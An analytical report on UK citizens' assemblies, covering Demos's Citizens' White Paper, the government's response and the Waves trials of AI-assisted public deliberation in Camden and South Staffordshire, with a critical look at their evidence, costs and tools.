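Some of the former ministers thought representing the public was their own job. They also feared voters would blame them for decisions they no longer controlled. Levin and colleagues replied that ministers would still decide and answer for the result. This deals with the worry about control but gives the public less reason to take part. The most common deterrent in the poll, chosen by 41%, was the belief that the government wouldn't listen.

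The Citizens' White Paper went too far when it suggested that participation could help to build a "governing mandate" for policies that had not been put to voters in an election. A hundred people chosen by lottery can show a minister what a cross-section of the country might accept after hearing the evidence, but nobody has authorised them to consent on everyone else's behalf. One former minister added that people who study an issue stop being typical of the public. The White Paper answers that the exercise is meant to produce informed judgement, and that a poll can then test the recommendations with the wider public.

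Ireland shows why that second step matters. In its 2016–17 assembly, 64% supported abortion without restrictions, and in 2018, 66.4% of voters chose to repeal the constitutional ban. The questions differed, but opinion had moved in the same direction. But Irish voters rejected assembly proposals on other subjects, according to Nation.Cymru's *Use randomly selected 'citizens panels' to help fight populism, says think tank* (2024).

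Most of the evidence on trust concerns participants. When Westminster City Council held a climate assembly of 47 residents in 2023, the share of members who felt that the council listened to them rose from 27% to 63%. This doesn't show that trust also rose among other residents.

The White Paper's best evidence about people who don't take part in an assembly is a test within its poll. Some respondents read about a fictional government decision made after a citizens' assembly, and others about one made without public involvement. In the assembly group, 44% said they would trust the government to act in the country's best interests, compared with 35% in the other group. The nine-point gap is encouraging, but respondents were giving a first reaction to an imaginary case. Real assemblies would also have to become well known, which Levin and colleagues accepted would take heavy publicity.

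Government Communications' *Communications and citizen participation toolkit* cites a larger gap, from a survey by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Among Britons who felt they had a say in what the government did, 57% trusted it, compared with 17% of those who felt they had no say. But people who already trust the government may be more likely to believe that it listens to them.

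The White Paper acknowledges that trust could fall further if ministers ignore a panel. To prevent this, it proposes that the government commit at the outset to what participants can influence, and respond publicly afterwards. Parliament could then press the government, but no one could force it to act. Melbourne's council adopted most of the recommendations that a panel of 42 residents made for its ten-year budget, and a 2017 study attributed this partly to the council's long history of consulting the public. Panels may therefore work best under governments that are already willing to consult the public.

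### The government's response

Labour had seemed receptive to citizens' assemblies. In February 2024 Sue Gray, Keir Starmer's chief of staff, revealed that the party was working on plans for them, but *The public is ready for citizens' assemblies* (Baeck, 2024) reported that "the kickback began almost instantly". Parliament, the Scottish government and the Welsh Parliament had all commissioned assemblies, but the Institute for Government noted that the UK government had not.

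In *Citizens' Assemblies*, a written parliamentary answer from September 2024, Cabinet Office minister Thomas-Symonds (2024) said assemblies could be a "useful complement to our representative democracy" but were not intended to replace it. Demos had never proposed replacing it. The minister pointed to guidance from the previous government and made no new commitment.

Officials later used some of these methods. In a 2026 article for The New World, *How to reverse the democratic doom loop*, Miriam Levin, the White Paper's lead author, credited the government with a "quiet, tentative" wave of participation, including public engagement on the ten-year health plan and on special educational needs, and a People's Panel on digital identity. She did not list the mission panels, the standing pool or the national assemblies. She also wrote that the UK government, unlike Scotland's and most others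 in Europe, had still made no commitment on participation. The communications toolkit explains when to use panels and assemblies, but it is only guidance. Demos's proposed duty would have required teams preparing bills to explain why they had not involved the public.

The House of Commons Home Affairs Committee commissioned workshops on work-related immigration, which Demos ran with the Commons and King's College London. Demos' *Your Voice on Immigration* (2026) reports that 89 people in North Tyneside, Leicester and Renfrewshire produced 13 principles to guide the committee's scrutiny of government policy. The White Paper had called for select committees to do something similar. However, participants considered only how to reduce work-related immigration, not whether to reduce it.

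Levin described one participant, George, a former member of the right-wing party Reform UK, who arrived expecting a "tick-box exercise" and left wanting the process to become part of British democracy. George formed this view by the end of the weekend, before he could know what the committee would do with the principles.

### From Whitehall to Everyday Democracy

Demos and its partner Involve also applied the argument beyond central government. Involve's *Could involving citizens help unlock true English Devolution?*, published just before the government's white paper on devolution, dealt with combined authorities, the bodies through which neighbouring English councils share powers. It recommended regional assemblies or panels to help settle disputed boundaries and powers, and a participation strategy in every devolution deal. It also recommended that each authority involve residents in its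 growth plan and in at least one major decision, and set up a regional pool of citizens.

Devolution became more prominent under Andy Burnham, who had replaced Starmer as prime minister by September 2026. JUST's *Why public participation must be the bedrock of devolution* (2026), by an organiser who had supported 17 climate juries and assemblies, welcomed Burnham's plans. Participants in those events had often been frustrated that councils lacked the powers to deal with the problems they faced, which limited what involving residents could achieve.

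Demos now runs a Collaborative Democracy Network, and one of its main programmes, Everyday Democracy, aims to make participation a normal part of public life, including in neighbourhoods, regulators and MPs' dealings with constituents. Levin wants it to become as familiar as jury service, so that everyone knows someone who has taken part. That would require far more people than a pool of 2,500, which helps to explain Demos's interest in using AI to expand deliberation, as in its Waves trials with two councils. Levin also accepts that some of these processes could make decisions themselves, which the White Paper had ruled out for national policy.

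In October 2026, Demos' *Northcote-Trevelyan 2.0* (2026) urged the Burnham government to give local leaders more freedom and to treat citizens as "partners in government". *Work in Progress* (2026), a guest paper Demos published the same month, drew on more than 50 democratic innovations from over 25 countries and called for investment in technology that would help democracies use collective intelligence. However, Lerman (2026) warns in *Toward a Framework & Evidence for Innovation in Co-Governance* that without careful design and research, new kinds of participation may reproduce existing inequalities.

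Levin herself concludes that, over more than 20 years of such work in Britain, participatory methods have "failed to deliver on their promise" to improve policy, rebuild trust and strengthen citizenship. She blames how institutions adopted the methods, not the methods themselves. The weak link between panels and decisions makes this plausible, but her explanation is hard to test because a supporter can always attribute a disappointing result to poor adoption. The White Paper had proposed an independent research programme that could provide more evidence by measuring how participation affects policymaking, its results and public trust.

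## The Waves trials of AI-assisted participation (2025 to 2026)

Demos set out to combine citizens' panels and online surveys in Waves, a €1 million programme. Panels give people time to learn and discuss, but they are expensive. An online survey can reach thousands of people, but most spend a few minutes on it and never have to answer anyone who disagrees. AI was meant to make the process "easier, cheaper and quicker", according to a conference listing from the civic technology charity mySociety (2025).

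Google.org, Google's charitable arm, awarded the money in 2024, and Waves began in May 2025 with Carl Miller as co-director. Camden council in London and South Staffordshire council in the West Midlands agreed to test it. The companies Remesh and PSi supplied platforms for collecting and discussing ideas, and CASM Technology built an AI tool for looking up facts. New Local, a think tank that works with councils, set up a network so that others could follow the trials, and 25 councils joined.

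Waves has four phases. First, as many people as possible answer an open question online. A panel of about 50 then learns about the subject and discusses the answers. The organisers take the panel's work back to the public for comment, and finally the panel meets again to reach its conclusions.

Before the first trial, New Local's *Co-designing Waves* (2025) pointed out that under this design, most residents would have to live with a policy they had influenced only slightly or not at all, and that it was unclear whether they would trust the result. Camden later surveyed the people who took part, so the survey can't show whether most residents trust the result.

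### Camden's conversation about care

Camden's trial ran from 22 September 2025 to 11 March 2026. It was about adult social care, the help with daily life that people may need because of age, illness or disability. Camden Council's *Who Cares?* (2026) gives a full and fairly frank account of the process.

| Phase | Dates | Participants | Tools | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Mass input | 22 September–26 October 2025 | Over 1,200 | Remesh | 2,235 priorities, sorted into 10 themes |
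| 2. Panel | Late November–early December 2025 | 41 | Zoom, PSi, KnowMore | Ranked themes and 71 ideas for action |
| 3. Mass feedback | 16 January–8 February 2026 | 564 completed responses | Remesh | Four questions for the panel |
| 4. Panel | Late February–11 March 2026 | 30 | Zoom | 28 expectations, in five groups |

In Phase 1, residents said what would matter most if they or someone they loved needed care, spending an average of 11 minutes on it. The council advertised on bus shelters and in a local newspaper, emailed its tenants and leaseholders, handed out leaflets and put a message on its telephone queue. Community organisations also publicised the exercise, and everyone who took part could enter a £1,000 prize draw. Of the participants, 59% had never been involved in a council decision and 64% had never drawn on care.

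Women made up 67% of participants and men 29%, although men were among the groups the council had made a special effort to reach. Just over half of participants lived in council-rented homes, perhaps because of emails to tenants. The council's later statement that "representative participation at scale and pace is possible" overstates what phase 1 achieved, because the trial reached a varied group of people but not a representative one.

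Nearly 800 of the participants offered to do more. The Sortition Foundation used a lottery to select 50 of these volunteers who broadly matched Camden's population, and 41 took part. The council paid them the London Living Wage. The White Paper had proposed using a lottery to fill the pool itself, whereas Camden's pool consisted of people who had noticed the project, answered the survey and volunteered. A balanced lottery can correct the surplus of women in such a pool, but it can't correct for the members' unusual interest in the subject.

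The panel met online three times in phase 2. Members heard from experts and ranked the ten themes, putting choice and control first and affordable, fairly funded care second. They then suggested 142 actions, which council staff reduced to 71 by merging duplicates. In a final vote, the most popular action was for the council to bring more care in-house, followed by higher wages for care workers. The project's impact report, Camden Council's *We Care* (2026), warns against relying on this ranking, because members had little time and the voting software had limitations. No one had checked the ideas for feasibility either, and the council was already doing most of them.

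In phase 3, residents read a summary and said what the panel should consider next. 1,123 people started the survey and 564 finished it. About a quarter had also taken part in phase 1. The project team condensed the responses into four questions for the panel, such as how to encourage more people into care work, and gathered extra evidence on the themes residents had raised. The questions were so broad that the panel could probably have thought of them without the residents' comments. The council consulted voluntary organisations separately, and their responses were more pointed. They felt that the discussion so far had neglected prevention and the strain on unpaid carers.

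Thirty of the 41 panel members returned for phase 4. The council did not replace the others because newcomers would have missed the earlier learning. Over 12 hours, the panel discussed funding and wrote down what it expected of individuals, communities, care workers, the council and central government. Each expectation had to include a reason and a description of what success would look like. Members agreed that 73% support would count as consensus, and the five groups of expectations received between 83% and 97% support.

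If everyone voted, those percentages represent 25 to 29 people. The panel wrote the expectations after the last mass phase, so the wider public never voted on them. The council calls the result a "mandate", which is too strong. Many of the expectations are also easy to accept. Few people would oppose acting "respectfully & with kindness", and a heading such as "Fair & Sustainable Funding" doesn't settle who should pay. Demos intended Waves for contentious local issues, and agreement on statements this general is a weak test of whether it can handle them.

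There is better evidence that members learned something. At the end, 83% said their view of their own role in social care had changed a lot, and 93% thought the outcomes fairly reflected the discussion. These figures are self-reported, though, and exclude the 11 people who left.

### How the tools performed

Remesh resembles Polis in some ways. A participant writes an answer and then agrees or disagrees with a random selection of other people's answers. Nobody could vote on all 2,235 answers, so an algorithm predicts the missing votes from those cast, then estimates which answers would win the widest agreement.

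Camden had technical questions about the predictions that it could not resolve with the company, so it used neither the predictions nor the consensus results. Miller, in *Digital Democracy*, describes Waves as using "bridge-based ranking" to find statements that appeal to people on different sides. Camden did not use the part of Remesh that came closest to doing this. It used Remesh as a survey, and its own staff analysed the answers. Among those who rated the survey, 71% gave it four or five stars in phase 1 and 78% in phase 3, after the council had cut the preliminary questions.

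PSi, a more ambitious tool, places people in small audio-only rooms without a facilitator, and its software nudges anyone who hasn't spoken. If groups can run themselves, an organiser can add more of them without hiring more staff. A Demos facilitator who listened in wrote in the organisation's *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* that some groups sat in silence at first but improved with practice. Between 83% and 93% of participants said they had opportunities to share their ideas, but one participant noticed that two others "hardly said a word", and several would have preferred to see each other.

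Several participants also found the discussions too long, although they lasted only 10 to 15 minutes. The facilitator thought a trained person could have kept the discussions going. Camden Council concluded that PSi was not fit for its purpose, because the rooms still needed some human facilitation and participants found Zoom easier. Staff also had to check PSi's AI analysis by hand.

PSi's voting works as a knockout. People discuss a few ideas in groups and vote, the least popular ideas drop out, and the rest go to new groups for another round. This worked reasonably well for the ten themes, because a larger share of the panel discussed each one. With 71 ideas, PSi shortened the discussions to ten minutes and ran four rounds. The first three quick votes cut the list to four ideas. Members were not guaranteed to discuss every idea, and a good one could be eliminated because of who happened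 to be in the group discussing it.

CASM Technology contributed KnowMore, a generative AI tool that answers questions using a fixed set of policy documents, reports and data, and cites its sources. Before the trials, Levin expected it to help both residents and council workers understand the material. Hardly anyone on the panel used it. Some members said they had no time or didn't think of it, while others did not find it useful or weren't confident with the interface. Its use was optional, and the panel could already ask experts questions.

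Because so few people used KnowMore, the trial provides little evidence about the quality of its answers or about whether AI could help citizens in other ways. In a 2026 study in Kirklees, West Yorkshire, AI assistants improved citizens' policy proposals. Camden's panel might have found that kind of help more useful than help looking up facts when it had 142 rough suggestions to work on.

In phase 4, the panel did everything on Zoom, including voting. By then, Camden had dropped or ignored most of the AI in the original plan, and the trial had become mainly a test of online participation.

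### Two verdicts on scale

In January 2026, while phase 3 was still open, Demos concluded that AI-powered technology can help to scale public deliberation, provided that organisers and developers take care to preserve the human side. The facilitator who wrote the article said it was still unclear whether deliberation could work without facilitators.

That second judgement fits the evidence better. Only 41 people had deliberated, while the other participants had answered a survey, and the tool that might have allowed many more to deliberate had worked poorly. Camden also blurred the distinction between deliberating and answering a survey when it wrote that the trial had shown how to "scale deliberation to involve over a thousand residents".

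The council was more cautious about the technology. Its July 2026 report to the cabinet, also titled *We Care*, attributes the large turnout to active outreach and trusted community organisations, and its account of the process also credits trained facilitators. Some panel members could take part only because the sessions were online, but others found the technology a barrier. Camden still prefers in-person or hybrid methods to fully digital ones. When it uses technology, it wants tools that are customisable, open-source and tested with users. Demos commissioned the technology for the trial and chose which tools to test.

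The trial also did not establish that Waves is cheap. Camden's delivery budget was £31,500, or about £21 for each of the roughly 1,500 people who took part. This excludes reporting and evaluation after the trial, and the cost of the Camden and Demos staff who planned the outreach, led discussions and sorted thousands of comments. Waves was meant to reduce this kind of work, so the budget cannot show whether the model saves money.

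The cabinet report asked councillors to note the expectations, not to adopt them as policy. The council planned to use the findings in a new care strategy, due for approval in 2027, and to send them to the national commission on social care led by Louise Casey. Much of what residents wanted matched what the council already heard from people who use its services. Perhaps the most useful discovery was that many of the panel's ideas were already in place. The council took this as a sign that it needed to explain its services better, and promised clearer and earlier information about care.

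### South Staffordshire's Local Plan

South Staffordshire chose a subject more likely to divide people. Its Local Plan will guide where new homes, businesses and green spaces go. According to South Staffordshire Council's *Shaping South Staffordshire*, national policy requires the district to plan for around 12,000 homes by 2045. Participants could say what kind of places they wanted and what should come with the housing, but the number of homes was not open to debate.

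South Staffordshire's first phase began in April 2026 and drew more than 1,200 people, about as many as in Camden. It was open to anyone who lived in, worked in or visited the district, again with a £1,000 prize draw. The council planned to invite a representative group from this phase to join the panel. *Shaping South Staffordshire*, a recruitment notice from Wheaton Aston Parish Council, invited anyone with one of those connections to register. Panel members would receive £250 for completing all four online sessions in June and July. A fixed payment for finishing may reduce the kind of dropout that Camden had. Like Camden's panel, though, this one started from a pool of volunteers.

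The panel produced principles for future housing, which according to Perton Parish Council cover affordable homes, green spaces, community facilities, healthcare, schools, the environment and the character of existing places. A survey from 20 August to 13 September then asked the public which of these principles mattered most. South Staffordshire Council had planned this phase for 13 July to 17 August.

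The survey improves on Camden's third phase, which asked only what the panel should think about next. Asking people to choose between principles gives the panel more definite guidance, especially when the principles may conflict, as affordable housing and local character sometimes do. The council also surveyed developers, landowners and lobby groups separately, which should make it easier to tell their priorities from those of residents.

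Waves changed its software for this trial. The phase 1 link in Great Wyrley Parish Council's *Shaping South Staffordshire* led to Comhairle (a Gaelic word for "advice" or "council"), an open-source platform built by the Scottish company CrownShy with support from the Scottish government. Liz Barry, who wrote the 2016 account of vTaiwan, is on CrownShy's team. Sanders and Schneier (2026) write in *Rewiring Democracy* that Comhairle combines several existing tools, adapting Polis to look for agreement, Jitsi for video meetings and Talk to the City for conversational surveys.

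CrownShy is also adding two AI assistants. One answers participants' questions from approved sources, much as KnowMore did. The other interviews people about what they have learned and drafts statements from their replies. They can edit or reject these drafts before anyone else votes on them. This could help people who find it hard to put their opinions into a short statement.

It is less clear how much of this South Staffordshire used. Perton Parish Council's *Shaping South Staffordshire*, an invitation to phase 1, told people they could share views and respond to other people's ideas, which describes Polis and Remesh equally well. Sanders and Schneier confirm that the trial ran on Comhairle, but their examples of the AI assistants come from a Scottish consultation on the space industry. South Staffordshire therefore probably used Polis, but its use of the assistants is unconfirmed.

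The council scheduled the panel's last discussions for the week ending 10 October 2026, to settle the panel's priorities and propose next steps. These priorities and proposals will inform the Local Plan alongside expert research, national policy and legally required consultations. The council has promised to explain at every stage how people's contributions shape the plan, so residents should eventually be able to compare the plan's policies with the panel's principles.
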